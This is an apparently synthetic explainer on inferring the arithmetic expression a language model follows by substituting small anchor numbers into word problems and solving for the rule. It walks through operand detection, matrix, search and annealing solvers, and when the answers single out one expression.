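# Recovering a language model's implicit arithmetic rule from its answers on simplified numbers

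## What does it mean to recover a model's arithmetic rule from its answers?

A language model is a computer program that continues text, and when the text is a question about numbers, the continuation usually contains a number. Recovering the model's implicit arithmetic rule means working out which expression relates the numbers in the question to the number in the reply, using only the model's answers and not its internal workings.

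*Reflection of Thought* (Zhou, Dong and colleagues, 2022) has a simple example. A paragraph of census data lists 10,477 households and 7,459 families in a county, and the question is how many more households there are than families. Models of that time often got subtractions of this size wrong, so Zhou and colleagues keep the wording but replace the two numbers with 10 and 7. The model answers 3. Since 10 − 7 = 3, a natural guess is that the model computes x1 − x2, where x1 is the number of households and x2 is the number of families. Ordinary software can then apply this rule to the original numbers to get 10,477 − 7,459 = 3,018.

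The operands are the numbers in the question that the answer depends on. The longer form of the census paragraph also gives the county's population, 25,764, but this is not an operand because changing it should not change the answer. The small numbers that replace the operands, 10 and 7, are anchor numbers. The model's reply to the altured question, 3, is the anchor answer, and one set of anchor numbers with its anchor answer is a group. The recovered rule is the expression that best fits the model's answers. One group is weak evidence for a rule, because x2 − 4 also gives 3 here, and a model that replied "3" to everything would give the same answer. Zhou and colleagues therefore repeat the substitution with new numbers and solve for an expression that fits the groups together.

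### Tokens and single-pass answers

Software called a tokenizer splits text into tokens, such as words, parts of words, punctuation marks and runs of digits. A language model uses the tokens so far to calculate a probability for every possible next token. The program running the model picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Each run of the model is called a forward pass.

Tokenizers treat numbers differently, and this changes what the network has to do. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026), in *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision*, explain the difference with the sum 347 + 231 = 578. Llama 3, Pythia and OLMo 2 turn each of these numbers into one token, so the network has to settle all three digits of 578 in a single forward pass. Qwen 2, Mistral and Gemma 2 cut numbers into digits. Their first pass only has to produce the 5, and the 7 and the 8 come out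 of two further passes, with the earlier digits already in view. (This is less of a relief than it sounds. The first digit of a sum can depend on a carry from digits that the model has yet to write.)

Numbers with more than three digits are split even under the coarser scheme. *AI-rithmetic* (Bie, Dick and colleagues, 2026) describes GPT-5's tokenizer as grouping digits in threes from the left, with any remaining digits in a shorter last token. Without their commas, the census numbers 10,477 and 7,459 would become 104 and 77, and 745 and 9, respectively. The first token of 10477 counts hundreds and the first token of 7459 counts tens, so the tokens do not line up for subtraction. Anchor numbers avoid most of this problem. The anchor answer 3 is one token under either scheme, so the model produces it in one pass, while 3018 takes two tokens in GPT-5's scheme and four in a digit-by-digit one.

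What the model writes before its answer also matters. In a single-pass answer, the model gives the number at once, without written steps or tools. The name is slightly loose, since an answer of several tokens takes several passes, but no partial result appears in the text. The model may instead write out its working first, which researchers call chain of thought, or write a short program, have a computer run it and copy the output. Working and programs usually contain an expression that anyone can read. Inferring the rule from anchor answers therefore adds most when the model gives only the number, although Zhou and colleagues also applied their inference to answers that followed written steps.

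Language models can do arithmetic in a single pass, but only on numbers up to a certain length. According to *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026), most models solve over 90% of three-digit multiplications without written reasoning, but even frontier models can't solve five-digit ones. Models can add longer numbers than they can multiply. Bie and colleagues asked leading models of 2025 to add numbers up to 100 digits long and write only the answer. Accuracy fell well below 100% as the numbers grew, except for a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that could run code. That version still made some mistakes, when it failed to use the tool or miscopied the result.

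An outsider may not know whether a closed commercial model worked out an answer itself or used a calculator. In *Efficient Numeracy in Language Models through Single-token Number Encodings*, Kreitner, Hager and colleagues (2025) tested eight frontier models and told them not to use calculators. They could not check whether the proprietary models complied, so they advise readers to treat those scores as an upper bound.

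### Function, expression, mechanism

"The model's rule" can mean several things that are easy to confuse. Zhou and colleagues write that they derive "the internal reasoning flow" of the model, and in the same sentence explain this as the arithmetic expression between the operands. An expression that fits the model's answers is different from a reasoning flow inside the network, so evidence for the expression may not be evidence for the flow.

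A function, in the plainest sense, is a list of inputs, each with its output. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lambda Calculus* gives the standard principle that two functions are identical exactly when they assign the same values to the same arguments. How those values are computed is irrelevant. Zhou and colleagues draw their anchor numbers from the integers 1 to 20 and try to keep the operand that was larger in the original question larger. For the census question, that leaves 190 possible pairs of different numbers, so the model's function on those inputs is a list of 190 pairs, each with an answer. One could collect the whole list.

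An expression is a compact description of such a list, and there is always more than one. For positive numbers, x1 − x2 and (x1² − x2²)/(x1 + x2) give the same values, and choosing between them is a matter of taste. Other pairs of expressions agree on small numbers but differ on larger ones. For example, "x1 − x2" and "the remainder when x1 − x2 is divided by 1,000" give the same answer for every pair of anchor numbers up to 20 with the larger first, but on the census numbers the first gives 3,018 and the second gives 18. The second rule is far-fetched, but both rules fit the anchor answers equally well, so we reject it because we prefer simple rules.

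The mechanism is the series of internal steps by which the model gets from the numbers to the answer. Two programs could answer the census question for anchor numbers using different mechanisms. Given 20 and 13, the first does column subtraction as taught in school. It borrows a ten, takes 3 from 10 and writes 7. The second looks up the entry for 20 and 13 in a stored table of 190 answers and finds 7. Someone who could only ask questions in this range would correctly recover x1 − x2 from both programs, so they would know the function and the expression but not which mechanism a program used.

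Larger numbers help in this case because the table has no entry for 10,477 and 7,459, but they do not help in general. A program that counts up from the smaller number to the larger and reports the number of steps gives the same answer as column subtraction for every pair of whole numbers, as long as the larger comes first. Correct answers therefore cannot distinguish the two methods. Distinguishing them requires other evidence, such as how long each one takes, the mistakes it makes when something goes wrong, or its internal steps.

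Cognitive scientists have long faced this problem when studying people. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) applies to language models a scheme that the neuroscientist David Marr proposed for any system that processes information. The computational level covers the problem the system solves and the ideal solution. The algorithmic level covers the representations and procedures that approximate this solution, and the implementation level covers their physical realisation, which for a language model means its weights and units. A recovered rule belongs, roughly, to the computational level, and "mechanism" covers the other two. Ku and colleagues include systematic errors in the evidence from which one can infer an algorithm, much as psychologists used reaction times and error patterns before they had instruments for observing the brain. However,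 inferring an algorithm from behaviour requires a further argument beyond showing that an expression fits a set of answers well.

### Intended rule and followed rule

A recovered rule can describe a model's answers perfectly and still be the wrong rule for the question. The intended rule is the expression that answers the question correctly, and the followed rule is the expression that the model's answers fit, apart from slips. Suppose a model adds the two numbers when asked "how many more households are there than families?" Given 10 and 7 it answers 17, given 12 and 4 it answers 16, and the recovered rule is x1 + x2. Applied to the original numbers, this rule gives 17,936. The method has recovered the followed rule and the addition is correct, but the answer to the question is wrong. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their method will not work well if the model does not capture how the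 numbers relate.

Irrelevant information is a common reason for a model's rule to differ from the intended one. Qu and Gomes (2026), in *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility*, work with school problems such as how much Janet makes a day if her ducks lay 16 eggs, she eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest at $2 each. The intended rule gives (16 − 3 − 4) × 2 = 18. Adding a remark that five of the eggs are a little smaller than usual doesn't change her income, but a model that deducts the small eggs follows (16 − 3 − 4 − 5) × 2 and answers 8. A model that has the right plan but makes a mistake in the multiplication might answer 17. In classifying failures of this general kind, Qu and Gomes separate wrong or missing operations, arithmetic slips and misreadings of the problem.

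*Can LLMs Reason Abstractly Over Math Word Problems Without CoT?* (Cheng, Cao and colleagues, 2025) also separates finding the expression from evaluating it ("CoT" is chain of thought). In one example, Weng earns $12 an hour and works for 50 minutes. A model can be given the story and asked for the answer, which is 10, or given only the calculation 12 × (50/60). It can also be given the story and asked only for the expression, either with these numbers or with letters in their place, where the answer is x × (y/60). The 60 is a constant that doesn't appear in the story. The model has to supply it from what it has learned about hours and minutes, so no anchor number can replace it, and a search that considers only the numbers in the text will miss it.

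If a model answers 3,008 to the census question, it may be following x1 − x2 and have slipped on a digit, or it may be following a stranger rule that gives exactly 3,008 for those two numbers. Ascribing a rule to anything means deciding that some of its outputs are errors in carrying out that rule. Cognitive scientists distinguish competence, the underlying ability, from performance, the observed behaviour. Ku and colleagues apply this distinction to language models and warn that a poor result may reflect the phrasing of the query or the method of evaluation. Deciding which answers are slips is still necessary with small numbers, but it is easier because there are fewer slips.

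### What the rule is good for

Zhou and colleagues had a practical purpose. Their models handled small whole numbers well and large or fractional ones badly, so they took only the expression from the model and left the calculation to software. This approach helps if models find the right expression more often than they evaluate it correctly, and Cheng and colleagues have evidence that they do. In Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models, calculation was the main bottleneck when the model had to answer without written steps. Letting the models write out the steps raised accuracy on the bare calculations by an average of 58.7 percentage points across four of these models, but raised accuracy on expressions in letters by only 6.7. This use of the rule has become much less urgent since 2022, because a model that can run code can do its own exact arithmetic. It still has some value because, as Kreitner and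 colleagues point out, tool calls take time and introduce their own errors.

A more durable use of the recovered rule is to check whether the model understood the question. One correct answer is weak evidence of understanding. Asked how much larger 4 is than 2, a model will give 2 whether it divides or subtracts. With 9 and 3, dividing gives 3 and subtracting gives 6. Comparing the recovered rule with the intended one shows whether the model was right for the right reason, at least in its choice of operations.

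Recovering a rule is also useful for studying models whose weights are private, as those of many leading systems are. For these models, Ku and colleagues observe, behaviour is often the only evidence available. Recovering a rule requires only sending questions and reading replies, which is why Zhou and colleagues could apply their method to GPT-3 through its public interface. The result describes the whole system behind the interface. If the provider's software passes the subtraction to a calculator without telling the user, x1 − x2 still correctly describes the answers, but it no longer describes arithmetic that the network performed.

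## How is an expression inferred from answers on small numbers?

Zhou and colleagues' procedure, SoLiS (short for "solving linear systems"), has three stages. The first identifies which numbers in the text are operands, the second replaces them with anchor numbers and collects the anchor answers, and the third works out an expression from the resulting groups of numbers and answers. The language model answers ordinary questions in the first two stages. The third stage is algebra or search, which ordinary software can do without the model.

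### Finding the operands

The longer census paragraph contains the year 2000 and the county's population as well as the two operands. A person can pick out the operands immediately, but SoLiS has to do so unattended, using data that doesn't label them. Zhou and colleagues borrowed an idea from research on image classifiers, in which pixels were erased from a picture to measure how far the classifier's score fell. Erasing a number would often make the question unanswerable, so SoLiS changes the number slightly instead.

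For a number x, the ten replacements are x + k·10^p, where k runs from −5 to 5, excluding 0. The exponent p depends on the precision of x and is 0 for a whole number and −1 for a number with one decimal place. So 10,477 is replaced by each of the other whole numbers from 10,472 to 10,482, and 98.5 by each of the other values from 98.0 to 99.0 in steps of 0.1. The model answers the question once for each replacement, with the rest of the text unchanged. If the ten answers include at least three different numbers, x counts as an operand.

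The model doesn't have to be good at arithmetic for this to work. In one of the errors that Zhou and colleagues collected, the model had to subtract 11,361,808 from 26,861,095 to find how many more Thai than foreign visitors Bangkok had. It answered 499,287 instead of 15,499,287, dropping the leading 15. A model that drops leading digits like this would probably still change its answer whenever the last digit of an operand changed, and the test only depends on whether the answers differ. The threshold of three also allows for some slips. If the model answers 3,018 for nine different populations and 3,008 for the tenth, it has given only two different answers, so the population correctly stays off the list of operands.

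The same threshold can exclude an operand that the model does use. In another of the collected errors, a diocese has 22,000 church members in 12 parishes, and the model gave the average per parish as 1833 instead of 1833.33. Shifting 22,000 by up to five in either direction keeps the exact average between 1832.92 and 1833.75. A model that always replies in whole numbers would therefore give at most two different answers, whether it rounds or truncates, and SoLiS would classify the 22,000 as irrelevant. Making the shifts proportional to the size of the number would avoid this.

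### Choosing the anchor numbers

SoLiS next replaces each operand with a random integer from 1 to 20. Small integers work well partly because they are so common in training data. In *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022) tested several GPT-style models on problems including arithmetic and unit conversion, and compared their accuracy with how often each problem's terms occurred in their training data. In some cases, accuracy was more than 70 percentage points higher for the most frequent tenth of terms than for the least frequent tenth. Current models could probably handle larger anchor numbers, given their success with three-digit products.

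SoLiS also tries to preserve the operands' order of size. "How many more households are there than families?" takes for granted that there are more households. Given 7 households and 10 families, a model might answer −3, 3 or 0, or object to the question, and none of these replies would be good evidence about the rule it applies to the original numbers. (The price is that the groups can no longer distinguish x1 − x2 from the absolute difference between the two numbers.)

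Small numbers make the calculation easier, but they don't help a model that follows the wrong rule. When Cheng and colleagues asked models for expressions in letters, Llama 3 8B gave the correct one for 45.7% of school word problems and Qwen 2.5 32B for 76.8%. Many of those problems, however, need more steps than the census question.

On DROP, a benchmark of questions about paragraphs much like the census one, Zhou and colleagues used six groups for two operands, eight for three and ten for four. With those settings, the census question takes 46 calls to the model, compared with one call to ask it directly. Testing the four numbers in the paragraph takes 40 of those calls, and collecting anchor answers takes the other six.

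### Turning expressions into linear equations

Infinitely many formulas fit any finite set of groups, so the third stage has to limit which formulas it considers. Zhou and colleagues allow addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, with at most three operations and therefore at most four operands. Some of these expressions are plain sums, and others have fractions inside fractions. The main idea of SoLiS is to rewrite them all in a common form by multiplying out the denominators.

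Take y = 1 − x1/x2. Multiplying both sides by x2 gives x2y = x2 − x1, and collecting everything on one side gives

x2 − x1 − x2y = 0.

The division has disappeared. What remains is a sum of products of x1, x2 and y, each with a coefficient of 1 or −1.

Nested fractions take one more step. Cohen (2026), in *The number of non-isomorphic arithmetic expressions*, discusses the puzzle of making 21 from 1, 5, 6 and 7, using each number once. The solution is 6/(1 − 5/7), which has the form y = x1/(x2 − x3/x4). Multiplying the top and bottom of the outer fraction by x4 gives y = x1x4/(x2x4 − x3), and clearing the remaining denominator gives x2x4y − x3y − x1x4 = 0.

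This works for every expression that uses each operand once. Cohen proves that such an expression equals a ratio of two multilinear polynomials, meaning polynomials with no powers such as x1². If two smaller expressions already have this form, A/B and C/D, and share no operands, then their sum is (AD + BC)/(BD), their product is (AC)/(BD), and their quotient is (AD)/(BC). A and B contain only the operands of the first expression, and C and D only those of the second, so none of these products multiplies an operand by itself. Subtraction works like addition, and a constant behaves like an extra operand whose value never changes. Once y equals P/Q, the relation Qy − P = 0 has the required form. An expression that uses an operand twice, such as x1², may not fit.

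The number of possible terms is easy to count. Each term either includes x1 or leaves it out, either includes x2 or leaves it out, and so on for every operand and for y. With n operands there are n + 1 such choices, and so 2^(n+1) terms, including the one that leaves everything out, which is the constant. Two operands give eight terms, three give 16 and four give 32. For two operands the general equation is

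a0 + a1x1 + a2x2 + a3y + a4x1x2 + a5x1y + a6x2y + a7x1x2y = 0.

An expression is now a choice of coefficients. For 1 − x1/x2, a1 is −1, a2 is 1, a6 is −1 and the rest are 0. For x1 − x2, a1 is 1, and a2 and a3 are both −1.

The equation contains products of operands, so it may seem odd to call it linear. But a group supplies the values of x1, x2 and y, which turns every product into an ordinary number, and only the coefficients remain unknown. Here are the products for three groups that a model following x1 − x2 would give:

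| Group | 1 | x1 | x2 | y | x1x2 | x1y | x2y | x1x2y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 7) → 3 | 1 | 10 | 7 | 3 | 70 | 30 | 21 | 210 |
| (12, 5) → 7 | 1 | 12 | 5 | 7 | 60 | 84 | 35 | 420 |
| (15, 4) → 11 | 1 | 15 | 4 | 11 | 60 | 165 | 44 | 660 |

The first row gives the equation a0 + 10a1 + 7a2 + 3a3 + 70a4 + 30a5 + 21a6 + 210a7 = 0, and each further row adds an equation in the same eight unknowns. The coefficients for x1 − x2 satisfy all three equations, since 10 − 7 − 3, 12 − 5 − 7 and 15 − 4 − 11 are all zero. The solver has to find such coefficients without knowing the expression beforehand.

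### Solving by matrix inversion

The most direct solver treats the table as a matrix and inverts it, which systematizes how one would solve simultaneous equations by hand. However, setting every coefficient to zero satisfies every equation, and doubling all the coefficients of a correct solution gives another correct solution. Zhou and colleagues prevent both problems by adding an equation that makes the coefficients sum to 1. With two operands, seven groups and this extra equation determine the eight unknowns. Three operands need 15 groups, and four need 31.

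The extra equation requires the coefficients to sum to 1, which leaves the matrix without an inverse for some rules. If the model's rule is plain multiplication, its equation is y − x1x2 = 0, and the coefficients, 1 and −1, sum to 0 however they are rescaled. The same happens with x1/x2, x1 + x2 − x3 and any other rule that gives 1 when all the operands are 1. Giving the coefficients random weights in the sum would almost always avoid the problem.

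This solver finds constants without any hint. For example, Weng's pay is x1x2/60, which can be written as 60y − x1x2 = 0, and inversion would recover the ratio of 60 to −1 from the groups.

A smaller version of the problem shows the solver at work. Suppose the rule is known to have the form y = a0 + a1x1 + a2x2, so there are only three unknowns and three groups are enough. The groups in the table give:

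- a0 + 10a1 + 7a2 = 3
- a0 + 12a1 + 5a2 = 7
- a0 + 15a1 + 4a2 = 11

Subtracting the first equation from the second gives 2a1 − 2a2 = 4, so a1 = a2 + 2. Subtracting the second from the third gives 3a1 − a2 = 4. Substituting a2 + 2 for a1 gives 2a2 + 6 = 4, so a2 = −1 and a1 = 1. The first equation then gives a0 = 0. The recovered rule is x1 − x2, which gives 3,018 on the census numbers.

Now suppose the model makes one small slip and answers 12 instead of 11 to the last question. The third equation becomes a0 + 15a1 + 4a2 = 12, and the second subtraction leaves 3a1 − a2 = 5. This time a2 is −0.5, a1 is 1.5 and a0 is −8.5, so the recovered rule is

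y = 1.5x1 − 0.5x2 − 8.5.

For 10,477 households and 7,459 families, the inferred expression gives 11,977.5, which is nearly four times the correct answer and not a whole number. An error of 1 in an anchor answer caused an error of 8,959.5 in the final answer. The anchor error raised both a1 and a2 by 0.5, which makes little difference when the operands are about 10. But the census operands add up to 17,936, so the same increase adds 8,968 to the answer, and the change in a0 subtracts only 8.5.

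The bad rule also fits its data perfectly, giving 3, 7 and 12 for the three groups as the model did, so there is no mismatch to show that an answer was wrong. A fourth group would expose the problem. The bad rule gives 14 for 18 and 9, so it would not match if the model correctly answered 9. Zhou and colleagues suggest collecting a few spare groups and comparing the solutions from different subsets. In the three-unknown example, five groups form ten subsets of three. If one of the five answers is wrong, the four subsets that leave it out will agree on x1 − x2, unless the anchor numbers in a subset give equations that repeat one another.

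This remedy soon becomes hard to apply to the full equation, because the number of groups roughly doubles with each operand and every group in a subset has to be right. If a model answers 95% of anchor questions correctly and its errors are independent, seven groups are all correct about 70% of the time, but 31 groups only about 20% of the time.

Some expressions can be recovered exactly with fewer questions. *Learning Arithmetic Read-Once Formulas*, a theoretical paper, gives methods for recovering expressions in which each variable appears at most once by substituting values and observing the results. The running time, and with it the number of substitutions, grows only polynomially with the number of variables, whereas the number of terms in the SoLiS equation grows exponentially. SoLiS needs more groups because inversion treats the coefficients as independent unknowns, even though most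 combinations of them don't correspond to any simple expression. However, the theory assumes that every answer is exact, and language models' answers don't meet that assumption.

### Searching the candidates

The second solver tests a list of candidate rules instead of calculating a rule from the answers. It applies each candidate to the anchor numbers and compares the results with the model's answers. A mistake in the model's answers can change which candidate scores best, but the solver will still choose a rule from the list.

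Zhou and colleagues restrict the list by allowing only −1, 0 and 1 as coefficients of the non-constant terms. This excludes no expressions without constants, because multiplying out the denominators never produces the same term twice, so no coefficient is larger than 1. The constant term can be −100, −1, 0, 1 or 100. The value 100 covers questions such as what percentage of a county's people are not English, where the rule is 100 − x1. The restriction on coefficients does exclude some everyday rules, including Weng's division by 60 and the average of two numbers, whose equation is 2y − x1 − x2 = 0.

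Testing every candidate expression takes far less computation than testing every setting of the coefficients, because there are far fewer expressions and most settings match none of them. Two operands have 10,935 settings, three have about 72 million and four have about three quadrillion. *Number of inequivalent expressions involving n operands* (Du, 2008) lists how many different expressions use each operand exactly once and no constants. Two operands give six (x1 + x2, x1 − x2, x2 − x1, x1x2, x1/x2 and x2/x1), three give 68 and four give 1,170. Even if the rule may ignore some of the four operands, there are only 1,482 expressions, and a computer can test them all on ten groups almost instantly. Allowing a constant makes the list longer but still manageable.

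The search counts how many anchor answers each candidate reproduces exactly and adds up the absolute differences between the candidate's results and the model's answers. If the best count reaches a preset threshold, the search returns the candidate with the most exact matches. Otherwise it returns the one with the smallest total error.

In the example with the slip, the model's answers were 3, 7 and 12. Suppose the candidates are again of the form a0 + a1x1 + a2x2, now with a1 and a2 limited to −1, 0 and 1 and with a0 from the short list. That makes 45 candidates, and these are the leading ones:

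| Candidate | Results | Exact matches | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 − x2 | 3, 7, 11 | 2 | 1 |
| x1 − x2 + 1 | 4, 8, 12 | 1 | 2 |
| x1 − x2 − 1 | 2, 6, 10 | 0 | 4 |

No other candidate has a total error below 12. The search returns x1 − x2 whether it ranks candidates by matches or by total error, and the census answer is again 3,018. The rule 1.5x1 − 0.5x2 − 8.5 fits the three answers better than anything in the table, but it was not a candidate because it has fractional coefficients. The search tolerates the slip because someone excluded such rules beforehand as implausible. The same restriction misleads the user when it excludes the model's real rule, because the search still returns the best candidate on the list.

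Exact matching is a sensible first criterion because it counts every mismatch equally, whatever its size. Another error in Zhou and colleagues' collection is a total of 111,113 yards for three field goals that add up to 123. If candidates were ranked by the sum of their errors, one answer like that could dominate the sum, and an irrelevant candidate that gives large numbers might rank first.

The second criterion is useful when exact matches are rare, as with division. Suppose a model follows x1/x2 and rounds to two decimal places. It answers 1.43 for 10 and 7, 1.83 for 11 and 6, and 5.67 for 17 and 3. The exact quotients have endless decimals, so x1/x2 matches none of the three answers exactly. But its total error is less than 0.01, while the next best of the six two-operand expressions, x2/x1, has a total error of about 7.5.

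### Simulated annealing

The third solver, simulated annealing, is for problems with too many candidates to check them all. It improves a guess by making small random changes. In the SoLiS version, the guess is a set of coefficients, and its loss is the sum, over all groups, of how far the left-hand side of the general equation is from zero, so a perfect rule has a loss of zero.

The solver starts with random coefficients of −1, 0 or 1. At each step it picks one coefficient, adds or subtracts 1, and recalculates the loss. If the loss has fallen, it keeps the change with high probability. If the loss has risen, it usually undoes the change but occasionally keeps it, because a solver that accepted only improvements could get stuck at a wrong guess that is better than all its neighbours. A setting called the temperature controls how often it accepts a worse guess, and the temperature falls during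 the run. The run ends when the loss reaches zero or the steps run out. If any anchor answer is wrong, the correct rule has a loss above zero, so a run that finds it may continue to the last step.

This loss differs slightly from the error that the search uses, because multiplying out the denominator unintentionally weights the groups. The equation for x1/x2 becomes x2y − x1 = 0, so if an anchor answer is off by 0.1, the loss grows by 0.1 times x2. The same mistake therefore counts twenty times as much in a group where x2 is 20 as in a group where x2 is 1.

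To stop the solver from settling on all zeros, Zhou and colleagues require exactly one term containing y to have a non-zero coefficient, which they fix at 1, and at least two coefficients overall to be non-zero. Allowing only one y term also prevents the annealer from representing the nine of the 68 three-operand expressions whose denominator is a sum or difference. For example, the equation for x1/(x2 + x3) is x2y + x3y − x1 = 0, which has two terms with y. The annealer's coefficients can go beyond −1, 0 and 1, so it can represent the percentage rule 100x1/x2, whose equation is x2y − 100x1 = 0. The search excludes this rule because the 100 belongs to a non-constant term. Reaching it takes the annealer at least 99 accepted steps on a single coefficient.

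Zhou and colleagues rate matrix inversion as exact but fragile, annealing as robust but liable to miss the best rule, and search as both exact and robust but hard to scale. Search performed best in their experiments and is manageable for up to four operands, so SoLiS uses it by default. With more operands, the number of model calls is likely to become a problem before the number of expressions does. Du counts 27,142 expressions for five operands, which is little work for a computer, whereas Zhou and colleagues estimate that five operands would require at least 50 substitutions, each with its own call to the model.

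## When do the answers single out one expression?

A recovered rule is identifiable when it is the only rule in the candidate class (the set of expressions the solver may choose from) that fits the model's answers. Two ways of writing the same function count as one rule. Cohen treats x1 − x2 − x3 and x1 − (x2 + x3) as one expression, and Du does the same with (x1 − x2)/(x3 − x4) and (x2 − x1)/(x4 − x3). A rule is not identifiable if a different function in the class agrees with it on the anchor numbers.

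Zhou and colleagues address this question only briefly. They write that random anchor numbers let their matrix solver find a solution "with a very high probability", but give no calculation. The counts, bounds and failures of SoLiS described below follow from their published formulas, but Zhou and colleagues do not report them except where noted.

### Coincidences among small numbers

Small numbers make the arithmetic easy for the model, but they make different rules give the same answer more often. For example, 2 + 2 equals 2 × 2, and 4 − 2 equals 4/2. Multiplying or dividing by 1 leaves a number unchanged, so a model that answers 9 when given 9 and 1 may be multiplying, dividing or just repeating the 9.

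With two operands, one can list every coincidence. Rainjonneau (2007), in *A131655*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of integer sequences, counts eight functions that use each of two numbers at most once: x1, x2, x1 + x2, x1 − x2, x2 − x1, x1x2, x1/x2 and x2/x1. SoLiS keeps the larger operand larger, which leaves 190 pairs of anchor numbers from 1 to 20. These are the pairs on which some of the eight functions agree:

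| Anchor numbers | Functions that agree | Number of pairs |
|---|---|---|
| x2 = 1 | x1, x1x2 and x1/x2 | 19 |
| x1 = 2x2 | x2 and x1 − x2 | 10 |
| x1 = x2² | x2 and x1/x2 | 3 |
| 4 and 2 | x1 − x2 and x1/x2 | 1 |

Some pairs appear in more than one row, so only 30 of the 190 cause any confusion. On the other 160, the eight functions give eight different values, and one correct answer is enough to choose among them. The census pair of 10 and 7 is one of these. (The rival x2 − 4 also gave 3 for that pair, but it contains a constant, so it isn't one of the eight.)

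### A bound on false matches

For four operands, Rainjonneau's count rises to 1,482 functions, which form more than a million pairs. A computer could check every pair, but a theorem about polynomials explains why coincidences are rare in general.

The degree of a polynomial is the largest number of variables multiplied together in any of its terms, counting repeats, so x1x2 has degree 2 and x1x2² has degree 3. The Schwartz–Zippel lemma applies to a polynomial of degree d that isn't zero everywhere. If each of its n variables takes values from a finite set S of |S| numbers, the polynomial equals zero at no more than d|S|^(n−1) of the |S|^n possible points, a fraction of at most d/|S|. *On zeros of a polynomial in a finite grid* (Bishnoi, Clark and colleagues, 2015) proves this as a special case of a more general theorem.

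Two rules agree exactly where their difference is zero. For x1x2 and x1 + x2, the difference is x1x2 − x1 − x2. For any fixed x2, setting this to zero gives an equation of degree 1 in x1, which has at most one solution. The proof of the lemma extends this idea to more variables and higher degrees. For degree 2 and numbers from 1 to 20, the lemma implies that two different rules agree on at most 40 of the 400 points, or 10%. The rules x1x2 and x1 + x2 agree on only one, where both numbers are 2.

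If six groups are independent, the probability that a rival of degree 2 agrees with the true rule on all of them is at most 0.1^6, or one in a million. Among 1,000 such rivals, the expected number of false matches is therefore at most 0.001.

Division makes the bound weaker. Comparing P/Q with R/T means multiplying out the denominators and looking for zeros of PT − RQ, which can have a higher degree than either rule. For example, comparing x1x2 with x1/x2 gives x1x2² − x1, which has degree 3. With n operands, each used at most once, the degree can reach 2n − 1, so the bound on agreement is 15% for two operands, 25% for three and 35% for four. Zhou and colleagues collected six, eight and ten groups on DROP for these operand counts. With all of Rainjonneau's functions as candidates, the expected number of false matches is therefore at most 0.0001, 0.0013 and 0.04, respectively.

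These figures assume that the operands vary independently, which order-keeping anchors prevent. With two operands, only 190 of the 400 points remain, and all 40 possible agreements could be among them, so the bound for degree 2 rises from 10% to 21%. With six groups, up to 0.09 false matches are then expected among 1,000 rivals. With three operands the bound becomes useless, because only 1,140 ordered triples remain and a polynomial of degree 3 can be zero at as many as 1,200 points.

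Giving each operand its own range avoids the problem. If x1 comes from 11 to 20 and x2 from 1 to 10, x1 is always larger and the choices are independent again. Bishnoi and colleagues also prove a version of the lemma for ranges that differ between variables. Its bound here is 20%, barely better than 21%, but the method also gives a usable bound for polynomial rules with three operands. In practice, coincidences are much rarer than the bounds allow. In the table, no two of the eight functions agree on more than 10% of the order-keeping pairs.

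Wrong answers make it harder to single out one expression than ordering does. If the model makes mistakes, the user might accept any rule that matches at least four of six answers. With a 10% chance of agreement per group, about 1.3 of 1,000 rivals would be expected to agree with the true rule at least four times, over a thousand times more than would agree all six times. Mistakes may also follow a pattern. If a model sometimes adds when it should subtract, its wrong answers all support the same rival, x1 + x2, and asking more questions would not remove that support.

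### When the matrix solver has no unique answer

The matrix solver also has failures that have nothing to do with coincidences.

The requirement that the coefficients sum to 1 rules out x1x2, x1/x2 and x1 + x2 − x3, whose coefficients sum to 0. When all the operands and y are 1, every product in the general equation equals 1, so the left-hand side is the sum of the coefficients. That sum must be 0 for any rule that these values satisfy. In total, the requirement excludes three of Du's six expressions for two operands and 10 of the 68 for three. For these expressions, correct answers produce a matrix with no inverse, and the software should report an error. But one wrong answer will usually make the matrix invertible, and the solver then returns a rule that fits the mistake.

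An irrelevant operand causes a different problem. Suppose slips in the model's answers lead SoLiS to count the county's population, x3, as an operand. The model still follows x1 − x2, so every group satisfies

x1 − x2 − y = 0.

Multiplying by x3 gives another relation that every group satisfies:

x1x3 − x2x3 − x3y = 0.

If the rule is y = x1 − x2 and x3 is irrelevant, the answers satisfy both x1 − x2 − y = 0 and x3(x1 − x2 − y) = 0. They also satisfy every linear combination of the two, (α + βx3)(x1 − x2 − y) = 0, so extra groups can't remove the ambiguity. Solving any of these combinations for y gives x1 − x2 wherever the first bracket isn't zero, so they all describe the same rule, but a solver that relies on inverting the matrix can't find any of them. Each further irrelevant operand doubles the number of independent relations.

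There may also be too few groups to invert the matrix. Depending on the number of operands, inversion requires 7, 15 or 31 groups, but only 6, 8 or 10 are used on DROP. With four operands, that leaves 32 unknowns and 11 equations, including the one for the sum. Zhou and colleagues still report results for the matrix solver on DROP, so they must have used either more groups or something other than an ordinary inverse, but they don't say which.

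When there is too little data, several equations can fit it. In *A Data Driven Approach for Algebraic Loop Invariants*, Sharma, Gupta and colleagues look for equations that stay true each time a program repeats a loop. They put recorded values of the program's variables into the same kind of table, with one column for each product. In their example, each pass adds 1 to y and then adds y to x. After one pass, the records contain only x = y = 0 and x = y = 1, and four independent equations fit them: x = y, x = y², x = x² and x = xy. None of these holds on longer runs, which leave only y + y² = 2x.

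Sharma and colleagues had a theorem prover check the proposed equations against the program's code. It returned the counterexample x = 3, y = 2, which showed that they needed more data. They prove that each counterexample eliminates at least one independent false relation, so the process has to end. A language model has no short program to check, so counterexamples can only come from asking it more questions.

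### Repairing the solver

The simplest fix is to drop the requirement that the coefficients sum to 1 and compute the null space, which is the set of all coefficient lists that satisfy the equations. A null vector is any non-zero member of this set. For multiplication, with seven suitable groups, every null vector is a multiple of the correct one, and the user can rescale it. For the census question with an irrelevant population, the null space contains both relations, and solving any mixture of them for y gives x1 − x2.

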